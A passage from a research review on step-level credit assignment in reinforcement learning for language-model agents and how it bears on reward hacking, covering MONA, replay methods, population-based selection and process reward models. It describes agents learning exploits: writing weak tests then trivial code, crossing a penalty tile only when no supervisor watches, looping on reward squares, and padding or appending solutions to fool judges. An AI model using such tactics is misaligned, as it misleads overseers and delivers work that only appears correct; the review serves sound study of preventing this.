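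PCCC-RL's advantage builds up only over a long run. When the two methods made one update from the same checkpoint with identical replay records, the differences were 0.12 and 0.36 points, neither statistically significant across eight seeds. C3, an earlier replay method, came within 0.9 points of PCCC-RL on both sets and was slightly ahead on a third. At the largest computing budget tested on MuSiQue, replaying actions uniformly scored 39.5%, compared with 36.8% for PCCC-RL. Much of the benefit over GRPO thus seems to come from replay itself, and less from how PCCC-RL rations it.

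Replay also requires the trainer to restore a state exactly. Meng and colleagues found no mismatches in about 40,000 checks of their local search service, but they note that live services and irreversible actions would need isolation or an emulator.

### Dividing one total among the actions

Adding a step signal to the episode's signal can change the episode's total credit. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, avoid this with a method called FACTOR. A small value model $V$ estimates the expected result at each point, and an action's credit is its immediate reward plus the change in that estimate. The method sets the first estimate to the episode's baseline and the last to zero, so the credits always add up to the episode's advantage. In the thin-tests example, accurate estimates give thin tests +0.9 and the shortcut +3.6, the same split as in return decomposition. If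 the estimate after thin tests is one point too high, the credits become +1.9 and +2.6, and the total is still 4.5.

FACTOR trains its value model by returning to two points in each attempt and running four short continuations from each. This takes 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, which it builds on, but only 1.25 times the elapsed time. The credits matched the sign of a separate, more precise estimate 84% of the time, rising from 77% early in training to 89% late. A second component distributes each action's credit among its tokens without changing the average, so a long action does not count for more than a short one.

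With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FACTOR beat SERL by 2.2 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, which Ma and colleagues describe as the environment with the longest tasks. Their supplementary analysis also found larger gains on longer attempts. Both patterns are what one would expect if credit assignment is the bottleneck. In another test that supports this reading, shuffling the credits among actions lowered success by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld and 1.2 on ALFWorld, but did not lower it on WebShop. Knowing which action deserved the credit mattered mainly on the longer tasks, where agents would also have more room to prepare an exploit.

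### What the reports measured

The table shows the WebShop results for methods that used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO's success rate as each paper gives it.

| Method | Method it builds on | Success before | Success after | GRPO in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | GRPO | 66.1% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| iStar | RLOO | 77.4% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| AdaStep | GiGPO | 77.6% | 82.4% | 66.1% |
| FACTOR | SERL | 80.0% | 82.4% | 64.3% |

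GRPO's figure varies by 16 points between papers, more than any method gains over its own baseline, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Within each paper, the gains are consistent enough to suggest that step-level credit helps on tasks like these.

The main results for all four methods are success rates and scores computed by the benchmark's own rules, the same kind of rules that supplied the training reward. None of these results includes a separate check for exploits, so they don't show whether better credit assignment made reward hacking more or less common.

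PCCC-RL comes closest to measuring it. Its training objective caps two kinds of unwanted behaviour: unsupported claims in the final answer (limit 0.08) and attempts to reach fields reserved for the evaluator (limit 0.01). While the average cost for either behaviour is over its limit, the penalty on that behaviour grows. The evaluator keeps the correct answers in a separate process, so the second cap applies to attempts and does not replace that barrier. Meng and colleagues report how often the agent made unsupported claims, but not how often it tried to reach the reserved fields.

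They also switched the step credit and the penalties on and off separately on MuSiQue:

| Step credit | Penalties | Joint exact match | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 30.1% | 17.3% |
| On | Off | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Off | On | 31.0% | 9.6% |
| On | On | 36.8% | 6.3% |

Step credit produced nearly all the gain in correct answers, and the penalties produced most of the reduction in unsupported claims. Better credit did not increase unsupported claims even without the penalties. This is mildly reassuring, but the score required a correct answer with complete evidence, so an unsupported claim earned no reward by itself. The experiment shows that a better credit method need not encourage bad behavior that goes unrewarded, but it did not test what happens when the score rewards that behavior.

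Meng and colleagues also corrupted the training reward while keeping the test scoring clean. They flipped up to 20% of the checker's labels, and two-thirds of the flips marked wrong results as right. At 20%, PCCC-RL's test score fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, while the score of the baseline with the same replays fell from 33.0% to 30.1%, so PCCC-RL's lead almost disappeared. Unsupported claims rose from 6.3% to 11.0% for PCCC-RL and from 9.0% to 13.8% for the baseline. If the flips were random, the agent could not learn a behaviour that exploited them, so the experiment tests noisy grading more than reward hacking. It does show that the benefit of replay depends on a trustworthy checker, and Meng and colleagues expect wrong labels to be the main failure in deployment.

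Observing commercial frontier models can't show whether better credit assignment increases multi-step reward hacking unless their developers publish how they assigned credit. If such a model cheats on an evaluation, the cause could be a loose grader, a long training run that found many exploits, or a credit method that traced reward back to the steps that set up the cheating. Separating these explanations would require training runs that differ only in the credit method and record both the measured and the true score.

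## Experiments that shorten the optimization horizon

Farquhar and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind, keeping the model, tasks and rewards the same and changing only the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps ahead from which rewards can influence the training of an action. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), cuts the horizon to one step and relies on an overseer's judgement to account for later steps.

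### The objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $i$ on every reward from step $i$ to the end of the episode. MONA trains it to maximize only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human preferences, or a hand-written rule. A single score can combine $r^I$ and $r^A$.

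To implement this, Farquhar and colleagues collect whole episodes as usual, cut them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run an ordinary policy gradient update. The update for each step excludes later rewards and a value function's predictions of them. The agent can still carry out long plans, because the approval can favour actions that help later. A language model may also plan without being rewarded for it, just as a model trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs.

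A version with a longer horizon lies between MONA and ordinary training. With a horizon of $M$ steps, each action maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})$$

The paper's formula counts steps slightly differently, but this version follows its experiments, in which $M=1$ is MONA. It truncates the horizon and adds an approval reward at the end. In the thin-tests example, the score at step 20 affects the tests at step 3 only once $M$ reaches 18. When $M$ exceeds 1, training one action also changes the rewards that earlier actions collect within their own horizons. Farquhar and colleagues find this coupling hard to predict but expect it to be milder than optimization over the whole episode.

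### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to prepare a later exploit. Their proof uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Its utility nodes represent the quantities that training maximizes for the decision in question. By a known criterion for such graphs, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to a utility node.

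Under ordinary training, every later reward $r_j$ is a utility node for the action $a_i$, and a path leads to it through the situations in between:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control all the later situations and rewards. Under MONA, the only utility nodes are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. The action still affects the later situations, but no arrow leads from them to either utility node, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

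Tests that an agent writes at step 3 can still affect the score at step 20 through the repository, but training no longer optimizes step 3 for that score. The proof holds only if the approval doesn't respond to later events. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

### The test-writing experiment

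Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a two-step coding task. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model Google released in 2024. It first read a short Python problem and wrote ten tests, then wrote a solution with both the problem and its tests in view. The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on another 500, and ran ten random seeds for each method.

A fixed language model scored the agent's tests. Each test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and nothing otherwise. In the reward, the average test score had a tenth of the weight of the solution's score. Coverage didn't count, so ten copies of one easy, correct test earned full marks. The solution earned up to 1 point for the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character.

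The paper calls this length penalty small, but it took 0.2 to 1.0 points off typical answers. A 300-character solution that passed every test would keep only 0.4 of its 1 point, while a function of about 35 characters that returned its input unchanged would keep 0.93 if it passed the tests. The reward for good tests is too small to offset this difference, and weak tests don't lower that reward anyway.

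Both methods used these same rewards. Ordinary training passed the solution's reward back to the test-writing step, but MONA did not. The ordinary agent reached a higher measured score than the MONA agent, but its solutions did badly on held-out tests, where the MONA agent did much better. Both agents tried the exploit during training, so MONA's advantage does not come from never having found it.

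In the transcripts, the ordinary agent began writing weak tests before it began writing code that exploited them. After 300 to 400 training steps both agents wrote better code, but the ordinary agent already wrote narrower tests. On a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word in a string, all its tests used a single word or an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested sentences, single letters and a string of spaces. After about 500 steps the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by testing the same already sorted list ten times and returning the input unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem by calling Python's sorting function.

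The instruction to act as a bad programmer limits how well the result generalizes. The researchers report that without that instruction, the agent given ordinary training still learned the exploit and the MONA agent still did not, but the MONA agent learned nothing new because the model could already solve the problems.

A more basic limit is that the experiment varies how far credit can travel, not how accurately the method assigns it. Only one step separates the tests from the score, with no unrelated rewards in between, so an ordinary policy gradient method can easily connect the two. The result shows that an agent can learn to set up an exploit when credit reaches the setup, and that blocking the credit prevents this. It doesn't show whether a more accurate method would have learned the exploit sooner, or found it in a longer task where a weaker method fails.

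In a separate two-step task about loan applications, ordinary training produced an agent that used the applicant's nationality, against the designers' intention, without alerting a monitor. MONA did not produce such an agent. Each method was run with five seeds.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the agents never settled into the expected hack. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to two agents learning at once and to much longer episodes. Weak credit assignment over those episodes could have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the instability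 of training two agents together.

### A longer horizon in a small gridworld

The two-step tasks allow only two horizons. To vary the horizon more finely, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 grid where an agent can push boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

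The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, with at most 50 steps in an episode. The step penalty totals at most 0.5 points, so it can't cancel the extra point for a second box. The ideal reward, which the agent never receives, subtracts a point for every box after the first.

The researchers trained the agent with tabular value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a separate value for every situation and works backwards from the end of the horizon. With $M$ backward passes, the agent optimizes over $M$ steps. They used the value function of the best policy under the ideal reward as the approval. The approval therefore reflected the designers' real objective, which makes the gridworld an easier test of MONA than the coding task, where the overseer's score ignored coverage.

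With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, the number of starting positions from which it blocked the camera increased. Value iteration computes the exact value of every action within its horizon, so credit assignment was equally accurate at every horizon, and only the number of steps it covered changed.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent was less consistent at short horizons and needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as much as the agent can earn by doing the task as intended. One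 likely reason is that random approval sometimes rewards a move that happens to set up the exploit.

The paper's appendix has three further checks:

- With a neural network and PPO in place of the table, averaged over ten runs, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera and MONA on the intended behaviour.
- When the researchers started MONA from a policy that always hacked, it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs, and the other two looked similar. This shows that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the hack.
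- In a version with four boxes, where blocking the camera took one, two or three of them, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared when the block needed more boxes. Designers rarely know how many steps an unknown exploit needs, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

The protection failed when the approval depended on what actually happened next. In one variant, a frozen model finished the episode after the agent's action, and training used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent had no reason to cooperate with its own later actions, but reward hacking returned because it could gain by steering the frozen model.

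The thin-tests example shows why. Suppose the starting policy finishes each episode from step 3. Thin tests then get 1 point more approval, the same gap that whole-episode credit would give. The replay methods for language-model agents compute step-level credit in the same way. Combining a one-step horizon with credit from replay would therefore bring back most of the incentive that MONA removes.

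Approval that accurately forecasts future reward has the same effect on training as observing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy for the whole episode if the approval equals the future reward the best policy would collect, and they offer this as evidence that a short horizon need not reduce performance. But the policy is optimal for the environment's reward, which in the thin-tests example is the measured score. Approval that met the theorem's condition would therefore teach the exploit, just as a potential that forecast the measured score did. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge whether a step is sensible rather than predict what it will score.

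### The thin-tests example with a one-step horizon

Suppose the developers use MONA to train the agent in the thin-tests example, and the agent takes its earlier tests into account when it submits. The outcome depends on which tests the overseer prefers at step 3. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Training | Approval at step 3 | Share of thin tests | Measured score | True score |
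|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Whole-episode credit | – | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| MONA | No preference | 10% | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| MONA | Slightly prefers thorough tests | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| MONA | Slightly prefers thin tests | 100% | 10 | 0 |

If the overseer has no preference, training stops reinforcing thin tests, and the agent keeps writing them at roughly the rate it started with. After thin tests, the agent still learns to take the shortcut in the last step, because the 10 points arrive immediately. The true score ends up unchanged because the agent gains exactly as much by giving up shortcuts that thorough tests caught as it loses by abandoning honest solutions after thin tests.

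If an overseer slightly prefers thin tests, the agent ends up with the exploit, just as it does with the scorer that gave short tests an extra point. The size of the preference affects only how long this takes. In the coding experiment, the test score could have caused a mild version of this problem because simple tests are easier to get right, but the MONA agents didn't drift into the exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still set up a hack by accident at any horizon shorter than the hack. They worry less about this because long exploits are hard to find by luck. That reasoning is stronger for elaborate schemes than for thin tests, which a careless agent writes without planning to exploit them.

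Their appendix also shows that a longer horizon does not always raise the return. In its three-step decision problem, an agent with a one-step horizon takes the best path and earns 91 points, while an agent with a two-step horizon takes the other path and earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the best path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would lead to these results. The one-step agent would compare 1 with −1 and choose correctly, but the two-step agent would compare −9 with 9 and choose wrongly, because the large third-step rewards lie beyond its horizon.

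Discounting can cause the same reversal. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. Without discounting, the left branch is better because its total reward is 10 and the right branch's is 0. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the right branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which exceeds 10 when $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent therefore goes right at intermediate horizons and left at very short or very long ones.

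This matters for reward hacking if the measured score includes a late penalty. Suppose the 50 points came from an exploit and the loss of 50 from an audit that later reversed it. A fully myopic agent and an agent trained over the whole episode would both avoid the exploit, but an agent with an intermediate horizon would learn it. Shortening the horizon part of the way can therefore lead an agent to learn a hack that it would not have learned with full-length training.

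### A reproduction with learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rebuilt the gridworld code and tested approval from learned models, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. Its results for exact approval are only partly independent of the original work, because Heath reran the value iteration but took the main neural network comparison from data the original team released.

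For the learned approval, Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack, then used the difference between the two predictions as the reward. The table compares the best of these runs with the released results.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
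| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval did neither in about 88% of episodes, mostly because it failed at the task. Heath attributes this to too little training and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The zero in the last column is therefore weak evidence for safety. Most configurations were run only once. Longer training could bring back either the intended behaviour or the hack.

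The classifiers also had an advantage that real overseers may lack. Training a model to recognize the hack requires someone who can already identify it. That is easy in a 4×4 grid, but the case for MONA rests on exploits that overseers can't detect. Heath didn't test either of the language-model tasks, which outsiders would struggle to replicate exactly because Farquhar and colleagues withhold parts of their training procedure as proprietary.

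### Selection outside the training loop

A short horizon applies to the rule that updates the agent, but developers also compare training runs, tune settings and keep the version that scores best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this selection can restore long-range incentives that the training rule leaves out.

One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. Constant cooperation averages 0 points per turn and constant defection averages −0.5, so cooperation is better in the long run. An agent trained with a discount factor of zero optimizes only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation here represents any behaviour that gives up reward now to change what happens later,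 which the designers of a myopic agent want to rule out.

With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. They often learned to cooperate under population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their training settings. Each agent still trained only on its immediate reward, but agents that happened to cooperate collected more reward and so were copied. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made the effect stronger.

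Selection can favour cooperation even when it is based on the reward from a single step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous turn too, so its current reward already includes the benefit. The same correlation can sustain cooperation without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because the algorithm credited the current move with a payoff that the previous move had earned. A one-step horizon therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour if the credit within that step is inaccurate.

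With MONA, the equivalent of this selection is choosing between finished runs by measured score. Suppose several runs of the thin-tests example, all with a neutral overseer, end with different rates of thin tests by chance. If a run writes thin tests with probability $p$ and has learned the shortcut, its measured score is $6 + 4p$ and its true score is $6 - 6p$. A run with 5% thin tests has a measured score of 6.2 and a true score of 5.7, while a run with 30% has a measured score of 7.2 and a true score of 4.2. Developers who keep the run with the higher measured score choose the agent that hacks more. If they repeat this selection during training, as population-based training does, most tests could end up thin even though no update rewards thin tests for the later payoff.

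Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of an action went to another agent. In the prisoner's dilemma this mostly worked, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, where recommending an article increases a user's interest in its topic and can attract or drive away certain kinds of users. Each recommender trained only to predict the next click. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed their users' interests faster and further than recommenders trained without it. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training led to less change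 than ordinary training.

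## Experiments that sharpen credit under a flawed reward

The MONA experiments varied how far a reward could travel back through an episode. A more direct test of better credit assignment keeps the horizon and the flawed reward fixed and replaces a coarse credit method with a finer one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made this comparison in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, and the finer method changed neither of their results. However, neither task contained an exploit that the agent had to prepare, so the comparison provides limited evidence about exploits that require setup.

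### GRPO and GiGPO on two gridworlds

The tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small grid environments. The agent trains on an observed reward, which corresponds to the measured score. The true score corresponds to a hidden performance function, which measures how well the agent does what the designers want. This function counts task success as well as safety, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that finishes the task unsafely.

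Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The prompt included the symbol representing the model and its four possible moves, but no information about the goal or the rewards. GRPO compared attempts in groups of four, with at most 50 moves per attempt. To test credit assignment, they replaced GRPO in two environments with GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state.

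In Absent Supervisor, a punishment tile lies on the short path to the goal. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Crossing the tile always lowers the hidden score by 30 points, but it lowers the observed score only when the supervisor is present. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses a version of the same environment, reports an observed score of 47 and a hidden score of 17 for an unsupervised crossing. In Island Navigation, the agent must reach a goal without entering the water, and the observed and hidden scores are identical.

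With GRPO, the observed reward in Absent Supervisor rose quickly for every model size, but the hidden reward stayed well below it and was near zero for the two smallest models. Two of the three runs with the 7B model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the 14B model reached about 40 and 25. Before training, all four models scored around −50 or worse on both measures, so training produced the gap.

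GiGPO's learning curves converged in the same way as GRPO's in both environments. Çağatan and Zhao do not say which model size they used for this comparison. They conclude that credit assignment is not the main problem, because finer credit cannot reinforce a safe path that the agent never tries.

### Exploration or the reward

That explanation fits Island Navigation well. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, and entering the water ended the episode. An attempt that ended early collected fewer step penalties than one that wandered for 50 moves, so GRPO favoured the quick failure. If an agent reaches the real goal in 1% of its attempts, only about 4% of groups of four contain a success, and no credit method can learn from the other groups how to reach the goal. One run with the 14B model found the goal and scored about 45. The smaller models failed to learn a correctly rewarded task,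 rather than hacking its reward.

Lack of exploration is a weaker explanation in Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is away, the short path across the tile earns more observed reward than the path around it, so an agent that tried both would still learn to cross. A prompting test supports this reading. When Çağatan and Zhao told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move, it explored more at first but converged on the same unsafe policy after finding the shortcut. Giving the model a longer record of its past moves or adding a small bonus for randomness did not help either.

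The 14B result also suggests that exploration was not the only obstacle. If crossing is worth 47 points unsupervised and 17 supervised, an agent that always crosses gets an average observed reward of 32. The 14B model reached about 40, so it must have avoided the tile in some supervised episodes. Its gap of about 15 points matches that of an agent that crosses in every unsupervised episode. Both figures fit an agent that avoids the tile only when the supervisor is present, which is the policy that maximizes the measured score. The figures are approximate, and the researchers stopped the 14B runs before they fully converged.

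A more accurate credit method should reach the same behaviour as a coarse one here, perhaps sooner. The experiment is good evidence that finer credit does not remove an incentive that the reward creates. It provides little evidence about whether finer credit helps an agent learn a setup many steps before the exploit. The shortcut here takes a few moves, needs no preparation and is rewarded at the end of a short episode, so both methods could find it almost immediately.

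### Boat Race and the limits of finer credit

Çağatan and Zhao do blame coarse credit for part of the failure in a third environment, Boat Race. The agent should travel clockwise around a track of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the right direction. The hidden score counts net clockwise progress. An agent can step on and off one arrow square repeatedly and collect the 3 points each time without making progress.

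The trained models did this. At 7B and 14B, the observed reward converged to about 22, while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for an agent that completes laps. Çağatan and Zhao argue that GRPO made the problem worse, because an agent that completes most of a lap gets a similar whole-episode signal to one that exploits from the start.

The signals are similar because the rewards are similar. The table compares eight moves of each kind, assuming one hidden point for each clockwise move.

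| Behaviour | Arrow squares entered | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full lap | 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 8 |
| Stepping on and off one square four times | 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 0 |

Over 50 moves, either behaviour earns about 25 observed points. Consistent with this, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without any training, usually completed laps and averaged 24 observed and 48 hidden points. Because the loop and the lap earn almost the same observed reward, even a method that credited every move perfectly would give the agent little reason to choose one over the other, and training settles on whichever the agent finds first.

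Stepping back off the square loses a point but makes the next 3 points possible, so the loop is a very short setup-then-exploit strategy. Attempts on such a small track often share a state, so the track would have been a better test of GiGPO than either environment in the comparison, but Çağatan and Zhao report no GiGPO run on it. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* provides a partial substitute, reporting that a small network trained with PPO on the observed reward finds the exploit by itself. PPO uses a value function to give each step its own advantage, so the exploit also appears under finer credit than GRPO's.

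### Credit among cooperating agents

A student project at Stanford also holds a flawed reward fixed and changes the credit rule, but it divides credit among agents rather than over time. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents to solve coding problems together. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read their conversation and code and gave the reward, without access to the unit tests. Park ran the tests separately to measure how often the code worked.

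The project compares three rules for assigning credit. The first gives every agent the team's full reward. The second credits each agent with the change in the monitor's score from resampling only that agent's contribution. The third has the monitor grade each agent directly. The table gives results on 50 held-out problems, averaged over five seeds.

| Credit rule | Monitor's reward | True pass rate | Gap |
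|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Separate grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Counterfactual credit gave the smallest gap and the highest true pass rate. Park attributes this to counterfactual credit tying each agent's reward to its real effect, but that effect is still measured by the monitor's score. The monitor tended to reward code that looked plausible. It gave at least 0.5 to failing code on 40.5% of tasks and less than 0.5 to working code on only 1.3%. An agent whose polished explanation raised the score of broken code would therefore earn counterfactual credit.

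The update rule makes the result harder to interpret. As Park describes it, each agent's credit multiplies the team's advantage. If an agent lowered the score in a below-average episode, both numbers are negative and their product is positive, so training would reinforce what the agent did. Counterfactual credits are also differences between two scores and usually smaller than the scores, so smaller updates may explain part of the lower gap. But the counterfactual team's pass rate on the training problems rose by 13 points, nearly as much as the shared-reward team's 15, which is some evidence against that explanation. The result is worth following up, but it comes from one pair of models and does not bear directly on credit for early steps.

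### How step scores create new exploits

Çağatan and Zhao's two credit methods both start from the same episode reward. Other methods give finer credit by having a learned model score each step, but the policy can learn to fool that model. *CAPO* (2025), a paper on credit assignment for reasoning models, argues that this is the main difficulty with fine-grained credit, and that GRPO resists reward hacking partly because its reward depends on little besides the outcome.

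Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) documented this in detail in *ScalePRM*. They trained process reward models that judge each step of a mathematical solution and then the solution as a whole. These models supplied the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem and no access to the correct answers. They tried several ways of turning the judgements into a reward. In the table, $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the solution and 0 otherwise, $k$ is the number of steps it approves out of $n$, and $c_j$ is +1 for an approved step and −1 for a rejected one.

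| Reward | Formula | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict, with no format rules | $y$ | Append an unrelated problem that it can solve |
| Verdict plus share of approved steps | $0.4\,k/n + 0.6\,y$ | Split simple operations into many small steps |
| Selective advantage, with no penalty on step count | The verdict's advantage, set to zero on steps where the judge disagrees | Write ever longer solutions |
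| Global step reward, with no penalty on step count | $c_j/n$ for each step, blended with the verdict | Put the whole solution into one step |

In solution appending, the policy attempted the real problem and then added a different one it could already solve. The judge evaluated the added problem and gave full marks. With the two judges that assess each step of a solution, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on competition problems fell to near zero. With a judge that gave only a verdict, accuracy collapsed after about 400 training steps. Every token received the same advantage in these runs, so the exploit came from the judge and not from finer credit. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it stopped the exploit.

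The second formula rewards step inflation. If the judge rejects a ten-step solution but approves seven of its steps, the reward is 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. If the policy then splits the seven sound steps into 27 and leaves the three faulty ones alone, the reward rises to 0.36 although the reasoning has not improved. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training, with simple additions spread over several steps. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

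As solutions grew longer, the selective advantage filter let almost every step keep its advantage, because the judge had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. The method looks safer in principle, since it never rewards a sound step in a failed solution or a faulty step in a successful one.

The global step reward pushed in the opposite direction, and the policy learned to wrap its entire solution in one step. The method divides each step's reward by the number of steps, so a fully approved solution earns a total of 1 however many steps it has. It then subtracts the average step reward across the whole group from every step. If that average is 0.1, each step of an approved ten-step solution earns 0.1 and has an advantage of zero, while an approved one-step solution earns 1 and has an advantage of 0.9.

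Learned scores can still be useful once developers close these loopholes. With the format rules in place and only the final verdict as reward, the best judge raised average accuracy to 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers. On three benchmarks, selective advantage reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

All of these exploits take place inside a single response, so they are single-step reward hacks by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. They show that scoring each step gives the policy an incentive to change what it presents as a step, but they don't show a policy learning to prepare an exploit for a later turn.

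### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when step scores are the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, and tracked whether its answers were correct. They did this with two openly available process reward models. The Skywork model estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its estimate at the last step as the reward. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

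With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. This was the safest answer because the reward was the lowest step score, and an attempt with no mathematical claims contains no errors.

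The researchers then measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style. On new problems, the untrained policy averaged 0.246 and the trained one 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing their mathematics lowered its average to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the total gain of 0.395. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it was not accompanied by more correct answers.

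Earlier in the paper, Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions and found that the scores usually changed by less than 0.1. For the Skywork scorer, this result is not directly comparable with the training runs, because the rewording test used a 7-billion-parameter version and the training runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The Qwen scorer was the same in both. Rewording barely changed its scores, yet the policy still found an empty answer that earned full marks, so developers who check a step scorer only by rewording existing solutions may miss other weaknesses.

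A small model can solve very few AIME problems, so GRPO had few correct solutions to reinforce, and the reward never checked the answer. The result shows how a policy can exploit step scores when nothing else constrains it. Most of the methods for language-model agents combine step signals with an outcome reward, which leaves the policy less room to exploit the step signals.

### Redistributed reward and added reward

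Methods that look alike, because both give every step a number, can differ in whether they change what the agent is trying to maximize. Zhang separates methods that reassign a signal derived from the outcome from neighbouring techniques, such as reward shaping, that supply a related signal of their own. For reward hacking, it also matters whether the step rewards still add up to the original return $R$:

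$$\text{redistributed: } \sum_t \hat r_t = R \qquad\qquad \text{added: } \sum_t (r_t + b_t) = R + \sum_t b_t$$

Redistribution does not change each episode's total reward, so the agent can exploit only the flaws that $R$ already has. Adding step scores $b_t$ gives the agent a second source of reward, which it can exploit even if the outcome check is perfect.

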